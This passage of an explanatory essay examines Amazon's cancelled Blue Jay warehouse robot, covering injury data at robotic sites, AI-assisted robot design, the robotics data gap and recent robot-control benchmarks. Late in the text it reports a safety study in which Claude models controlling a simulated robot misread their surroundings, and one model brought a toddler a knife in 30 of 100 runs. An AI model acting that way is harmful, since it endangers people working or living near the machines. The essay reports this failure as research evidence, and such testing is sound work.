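The most careful evidence comes from *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), which uses yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries, defined as those that made people miss work, and a 77% increase in injuries that did not.

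Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how common each kind of injury was before the robots arrived. For example, a warehouse that had three severe and three non-severe injuries per 100 workers would then have 1.8 and 5.3. The total would rise from 6 to 7.1, but fewer people would be hurt badly enough to stay at home.

The researchers also found that during busy periods such as Prime Day, sprains and strains rose more, relative to injuries such as cuts and fractures, in robotic warehouses than in older ones. Extra staff or longer hours alone should have raised both kinds of injury, so this result suggests that the intensity of the work contributed.

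Workers' accounts fit that explanation. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse employees. Those at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and preferred it to work in older warehouses. They also reported pick rates two to three times higher in some cases, and work so repetitive that some burned out.

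The study's comparison is limited because Amazon did not choose at random which buildings got robots, and those buildings may have differed from the others in ways the records don't capture. An injury also counts as non-severe if the employer gives the person lighter duties instead of sending them home. If robotic warehouses had more light work available, some of the apparent shift from severe to non-severe injuries would reflect reassignments rather than milder injuries.

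"Non-severe" can also be misleading, because the union coalition's figures for 2024 imply that the average light-duty case at Amazon involved nearly two months of restricted work.

The results may not apply directly to Blue Jay, because the robots in most of these warehouses carried shelves to people, who still did the reaching and lifting but at a faster pace. Blue Jay would have done much of that work itself. It could have avoided the harm the study found if Amazon did not make the people around it do the remaining work faster.

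### Amazon's reply and the newer figures

Critics made cruder comparisons before this study. In 2020, the news organization Reveal found injury rates 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) noted that this was only a correlation. Amazon said the numbers were inflated because it gives injured workers time off to recover. OnLabor cites the union coalition's rate of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54% higher than at other sites.

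Amazon later reported the opposite for 2022, with its robotic sites having lower rates of both recordable injuries overall and injuries that caused lost working time. Both claims could be true, since they cover different years. But simply comparing sites with and without robots also means comparing buildings that do different work, so the study's results deserve more weight than either claim.

In a 2024 report, a US Senate committee blamed the pace of work for injuries at Amazon's warehouses. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's summary, the committee found that injuries fell in 2020 after Amazon relaxed its production demands to allow for COVID-19 measures. An internal team recommended easing the pressure, but Amazon's leaders mostly rejected the advice. Amazon called the report's main premise "fundamentally flawed" and accused the committee of twisting information to fit a false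 narrative.

InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Amazon again described findings by the unions and the committee as flawed and based on outdated data. It does not report a reply to Burtch and colleagues. Their data are also old, ending in 2020, but the age of the data doesn't account for the pattern they found.

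Amazon's newer injury records look partly similar. The union coalition calculated these rates per 100 full-time workers across Amazon's US warehouses, delivery stations and other logistics buildings:

| Type of injury | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed work | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Other recordable | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
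| All recordable (rounded separately) | 6.6 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The rate of injuries that made people miss work fell by more than half, while the rate of injuries that put people on light duties rose by about a third, with nearly all of that rise in 2021. Robots may have contributed to both changes, but the end of the pandemic measures or a decision to give more injured people light duties may have too.

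The coalition also found 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. Its "serious" category includes light-duty cases, so it is much broader than "severe" in the study. The gap shows that Amazon does worse than the rest of its industry, but not how much of the difference is due to robots.

Amazon's 2025 results, published in March 2026, show that its worldwide recordable injury rate fell 43% in six years and its rate of injuries with lost working time fell 70%. The newest US warehouse figures break with the earlier pattern, because the recordable rate fell 16% in a year while the lost-time rate stayed flat. The whole improvement therefore came from injuries that did not keep people off work. Combined with the coalition's 2024 figures, this implies that such injuries, which Burtch and colleagues found to be more common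 around robots, fell by roughly a fifth.

Amazon had more than a million robots by then, so these injuries do not have to increase every year as the fleet grows. Amazon credits part of its progress to Robin, Cardinal and Proteus, which lift packages and move heavy carts. But the company-wide figures combine sites with and without robots, so they can't show whether the machines, slower work or something else caused the improvement.

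## What does Blue Jay show about how fast AI can improve physical robots?

Blue Jay suggests that AI can make designing a warehouse robot much faster, but a quickly designed robot can still be expensive to build and install. Amazon developed a working machine in little more than a year, then dropped it within months, reportedly because of hardware costs and a change of warehouse plans. Since about August 2026, general-purpose AI models have become much better at controlling robots, though they are still slow and expensive to run. This progress makes a common explanation for such setbacks less reasonable than it was, namely that AI improves more slowly in machines than in software because there is so little data on physical action to train it with.

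### Where the saved time could have come from

Amazon said that advances in AI, digital twins, and data and experience from its existing robots cut development time from three or more years to just over one. It did not say how much time each saved. Experience alone could account for a good part of the time saved. Amazon's engineers had already built several robotic arm systems before Blue Jay, so they would probably have developed another one faster even without better AI.

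A simple formula shows how much of the work must have sped up. If a project used to take T months, and new tools make a share f of the work s times faster, it now takes

T × (1 − f + f / s).

Suppose development used to take 36 months and took 13 for Blue Jay. If the tools made the affected work five times faster, that work must have filled about 80% of the old schedule, and at least 64% even if they made it instantaneous. Everything else, including ordering parts, assembling the arms and installing them in South Carolina, had to fit into the remaining 7 to 13 months. That is feasible for one machine, and Amazon seems to have stopped counting at the first live test. It would be much harder for a robot that Amazon had to produce in quantity.

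There is good evidence that AI speeds up robot programming. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked two teams of employees without robotics expertise to operate an off-the-shelf robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that a newer Claude model, tested later without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks the teams had completed. The August 2025 model, working alone, had got stuck connecting to the robot. Amazon's engineers know how to connect to a robot, so they would gain less than those teams. The robot dog was also ready-made, so nobody had to design, manufacture or install it.

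### Simulating, changing and building

The loop begins with a digital twin that contains the station's shapes, weights and motors, and estimates of how surfaces rub and bend. Engineers put virtual products into the containers, run the control software, and count missed grips, collisions and items moved per hour. They then change part of the design, such as the distance between two arms, and run the model again. When a version does well, they build it, measure where the real machine differs from the model, and correct the model before the next round.

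Amazon's engineers tried dozens of virtual versions of Blue Jay. Building and testing 24 physical versions one after another would have taken four years if each had taken two months. Engineers can run many virtual versions at the same time and build only the best.

Engineers also trained Blue Jay's AI in the simulator, and Brady told Inside Retail that they could do so "through simulation alone". At the same event Aaron Parness, director of applied science at Amazon Robotics, said the systems that win would be "the ones that learn from contact". These remarks are a little hard to reconcile, because a model trained only in simulation has had no contact with real objects. Brady's remark also seems to conflict with Amazon's claim that data from its working robots helped. All three statements could be true if Amazon used that data to make the simulator more realistic, or if Brady meant only the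 first version of the model.

A standard way to prepare such a model for real work is to train it on thousands of random variations in friction, weight and lighting, so that conditions in the real warehouse fall within the range it has already encountered. Amazon has not said whether it did this for Blue Jay.

### What a simulator can predict

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) writes that simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips but is unreliable for handling objects. Gripping, he explains, depends on exact points of contact, tiny deformations and friction that changes with microscopic differences in a surface. These are very hard to measure, and simulated motion may look realistic but still be wrong. An error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

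Blue Jay reportedly gripped with suction, where a small fold in a plastic bag can let air in and break the seal. Goldberg's distinction suggests roughly the following for a station of this kind, though the last three rows go beyond what Goldberg discusses:

| Question | Can simulation answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can each arm reach every container? | Yes | It is a matter of geometry |
| Will the arms hit each other? | Mostly | The answer holds if the finished machine matches its drawings |
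| Will suction hold a flat, rigid box? | Fairly well | The contact is simple |
| Will suction hold a limp or wrinkled bag? | Poorly | Small folds decide whether the cup seals |
| How soon will cups and cables wear out? | Poorly | Dirt and repeated bending take months to do their damage |
| How long will a repair take? | Poorly | It depends on the staff, their tools and how easily they can reach the part |
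| What will assembly and installation cost? | Partly | A model can show the order of steps, but not late parts or mistakes on site |

Odd packaging therefore causes trouble even when the layout is right, and a small prediction error can matter a lot. If a simulator predicts that 99% of picks will succeed but only 96% do, a station attempting 800 picks an hour will fail 32 times an hour instead of 8. It will need four times as much human help as its designers planned for.

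Cameras cause a similar problem. In October 2026, a simulated contest called RoboColiseum tested four leading general-purpose AI models as robot controllers. Adding visual noise or partly blocking the lens lowered all four models' scores, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Warehouse cameras collect dust, which a simulation includes only if someone adds it.

### The data gap

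Goldberg's paper is also the best-known statement of the data argument. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. Robots instead need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year of data, which people and robots had gathered in less than a year. At that rate, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for robots as ChatGPT was trained on.

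The estimate shows how large the gap is, but it is a poor guide to when the gap will close, because it is based on a constant rate of data collection. If companies gathered one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount each year, they would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. If the amount grew tenfold each year, they would pass it in the sixth. Goldberg accepts that training on large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disputes only how soon.

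Goldberg considers several ways to get the data. People can steer robots by remote control and record every movement, but this is slow and takes skill. Simulation has the problems described above. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people handling things, but software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat video. Working robots produce real data around the clock, but companies save little of it. Most factory robots also repeat the same few movements.

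The paper proposes starting with jobs where the objects vary but the task doesn't, such as sorting parcels. Engineers would combine learned software with "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules based on geometry and physics that they can test and replace one at a time. This would make the robots reliable enough for customers to use, and the robots would then collect data for similar tasks. Goldberg's examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Goldberg co-founded Ambi and so has a commercial interest in this approach.

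Amazon is unusually well placed to follow that advice. Robin has sorted more than 2 billion packages, which at Ambi's ratio of data to packages would amount to about 440 years of data, if Amazon had kept it all. That is far more than the largest collection Goldberg mentions, but less than half a percent of 100,000 years, and nearly all of it covers a single task. Blue Jay looks like the next step Goldberg recommends, from sealed packages to loose products, but it could collect data only while it was working. If Blue Jay had three arms, as one trade group reported, and they ran 20 hours a day for ten weeks, they produced about half a year of data.

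Other prominent figures expect much faster progress. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia believe that training on more data will produce humanoid factory workers and butlers within a few years. Both run companies that would profit if this happened. A companion article to Goldberg's, by roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich, describes a heated debate in the field between those who want more data and those who favor engineering.

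### Learning from fewer examples

One reply to Goldberg is that robots may need far less data. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who designed a set of hard household tasks and saw robots complete them within months. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require sensing force. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, got robots to do both with cameras alone by adding more demonstrations. People steered the robot through each task hundreds of times, and a model learned from the recordings.

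Collecting hundreds of demonstrations per task takes little robot time. If a task needs 300 demonstrations of two minutes each, they take ten hours. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take about 11 years of robot time, which a hundred robots could supply in a few weeks of continuous work. But a robot trained on 10,000 separate tasks might still fail at the next one. The calculation also depends on the model having had plenty of earlier training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a model that adapts to an unfamiliar robot with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training, but that model has already been trained extensively.

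In July 2026 progress on fine handling still looked slow. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said true dexterity was a distant goal and robots learned far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the company's model at the time succeeded in 74.2% of general picking and placing with simple grippers. With five-fingered hands, it succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. Blue Jay used suction cups instead of fingers, so slow progress on controlling fingers would not have held it back much.

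### What changed in autumn 2026

Another reply is that robots can use models trained on text and images. Until recently the evidence for this was mixed. In the October RoboColiseum contest, the general-purpose models beat specialized robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialized model at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognized a pot but gripped it clumsily. When the researchers told it to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted it without trouble.

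In November, newer general-purpose models took the lead. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot-control software across many benchmarks and ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of every specialized system. Its index measures the odds that one system outscores another on the same benchmark. The leading system's odds rose more than 9-fold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. On precision tasks, they rose 21-fold in the same three months, after no measurable progress in the previous twelve.

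These odds don't mean that robots can do nine times as much. A more direct measure is the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time, which rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months, still a very large change. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) also describes general-purpose models beating the best specialized ones at handling objects.

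It is unclear how much this refutes the data argument. Playground believes that AI companies are now training their models specifically to use robots. Models that write better code usually control robots better too, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds. If Playground is right, robot data still matters, and the companies have found a way to get a lot out of fairly little of it. If the gain comes from general ability instead, the gap Goldberg measured may matter much less than it seemed to in 2025. Playground acknowledges that public results can't settle the question.

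How engineers connect a model to a robot also makes a large difference. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. That fits Goldberg's advice to combine learning with engineered parts. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a somewhat different result for GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. Working directly from camera images, the model succeeded 90% of the time on a difficult object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it had to choose from a fixed list of movements using only text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. The robots and models differed, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

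Speed and cost are now the more obvious obstacles. Playground reports that on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model fully finishes one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Most of that goes to failed attempts, since Playground's projections imply that a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. If the recent pace of improvement lasts another year, the model would finish nine in ten of these tasks, for about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish only a quarter.

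Even $12 would be about 90 times the 13 cents roughly estimated earlier for a stow by a person. The benchmark's tasks are much harder than stowing, so this overstates the difference, but Toropov's simpler trials also cost about $5 each. A warehouse would more likely use such a model to write and correct control software, or to rescue a stuck station, and leave routine picks to something smaller and faster. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* points to the same delays between commands and adds that established robotic systems may still be more reliable.

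A model that responds safely in text can also make mistakes when it controls a machine. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models everyday situations, first as written questions and then as control of a simulated robot. The models' written answers were nearly always safe. When controlling the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use, but a warehouse where people work near the machines would have to test for such errors.

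Forecasts about robots have a poor record, so extrapolating three months of progress to another year calls for caution. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who thought in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

### Why 96% and 61% are not comparable

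Two results from November 2026 seem to show how well robots work now. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot running the company's models succeeded 96% of the time. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported that the best language model had succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated runs. The tests had little in common:

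| | Mercedes-Benz trial | Artificial Analysis test |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Working production lines in Hungary and Germany | Simulated rooms |
| Robot | Apptronik's Apollo 2 | Unitree G1 |
| AI | Two models specialized for robots | GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model |
| Preparation | A few weeks of additional training | Five practice runs per task |
| Work | Putting metal brackets into containers in the right order | Ten different household and industrial tasks |
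| Number of trials | Not published | 100 |

The 96% is the success rate of a system that its developers had prepared for one job, while the 61% is a general-purpose model's average across ten unfamiliar jobs after brief practice, each time in a new room. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether reality is easier than simulation or whether specialized models beat general ones.

The average of 61 also combines very different results from different tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model also reached the goal in every walking test. Those four tasks appear to account for 40 of the 61 successes, which leaves about 21 in the other 60 runs. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90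 runs.

On the conveyor task, which is the closest to factory work, the general-purpose model succeeded in all ten runs, which is better than 96%. But with so few runs, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would still have about a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

The Mercedes-Benz figure is hard to interpret for a similar reason. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not publish the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line. If the 96% came from 24 successes in 25 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, but if it came from 960 in 1,000, the true rate would almost certainly be above 94%. It is also unclear what counts as one success. If the 96% applies to each bracket, and a container needs ten brackets, the robot would fill only about 66% of containers without a mistake.

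Still, this is probably the closest recent result to what Blue Jay did, since the robot picks single objects from bulk storage and gathers them for a particular order. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance fell only slightly when the system moved to the real production line, according to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). That is encouraging, because robots often perform worse in new surroundings. But the robot's task is less varied than Blue Jay's, because a metal bracket always has the same shape and a same-day site stocks 100,000 or more different products.

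凤凰网 also reports that in broader tests, across more than 200 real tasks, the new model raised success rates by 30% to 100% over an earlier one and worked 20% to 30% faster. If these are relative increases, the largest gains, a doubling of the success rate, came on tasks where the older model had failed at least half the time.

### Technology or business: Scout and Walmart's robots

Better AI might not have saved Blue Jay, as two older cancellations show that robot projects can end for other reasons. One was Scout, a six-wheeled Amazon robot about the size of a picnic cooler that carried parcels along sidewalks. Amazon introduced it in January 2019 and tested it first in Washington State, then in California, Georgia and Tennessee. In October 2022, Bloomberg reported that Amazon was ending the field tests. A spokesperson said Amazon had learned from feedback that parts of the program "weren't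 meeting customers' needs". Amazon said it would match the roughly 400 people who worked on Scout to other jobs.

Amazon's explanation suggests that it ended Scout mainly because of shortcomings in the service. Customers had to come outside and take the parcel out of the robot, while a driver can leave it at the door. The problem was also partly technical, since a robot that could climb steps and set a parcel down would have been more useful. Amazon was also cutting costs across the company that autumn, so the project may have ended partly because it was far from making money.

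The business explanation is clearer in Walmart's case. Walmart used robots from Bossa Nova Robotics that rolled along the aisles and scanned the shelves for missing products and wrong prices. In January 2020 the companies planned to put them in 1,000 stores. The robots were in about 500 when Walmart ended the contract, The Wall Street Journal reported that November. According to the newspaper's sources, Walmart had found simpler methods that worked about as well. During the pandemic many more employees were walking the aisles to collect online orders, and they could spot empty shelves. The head of Walmart's US stores reportedly also worried about how shoppers would react to the robots.

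Shelf scanning itself continued. In 2022 Sam's Club, a warehouse chain that Walmart owns, added scanning equipment to the floor-cleaning robots in almost 600 of its clubs. Those robots were already driving up and down the aisles, so the benefits of scanning no longer had to cover the cost of a whole robot.

| Project | How far it got | Main reported reason for ending it | Signs of technical trouble |
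|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | Field tests in four states | It did not meet customers' needs | It could not leave a parcel at the door |
| Walmart's shelf scanners | About 500 stores | Simpler methods worked about as well | None reported |
| Blue Jay | One site | High cost and a change of warehouse design | Difficult manufacturing and installation, but no reported failure of the AI |

The last column may be incomplete, since companies rarely publish a failed robot's error rates, and the phrase "customers' needs" could also cover technical problems. Based on public evidence, though, Blue Jay had the most serious hardware problems of the three, and business reasons mattered in every case.

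In the invented cost example from earlier, better AI might not have cut costs much. Human help accounted for $50,000 of the station's $400,000 annual cost, so an AI that never made a mistake would have saved at most an eighth of the total. Halving the price of building and installing the station would have saved $125,000. Better AI could also have handled some of the 25% of item types that Blue Jay couldn't, which might have been more valuable than avoiding mistakes. Better AI would have helped Walmart's scanners less, because employees collecting orders could already see which shelves were empty.
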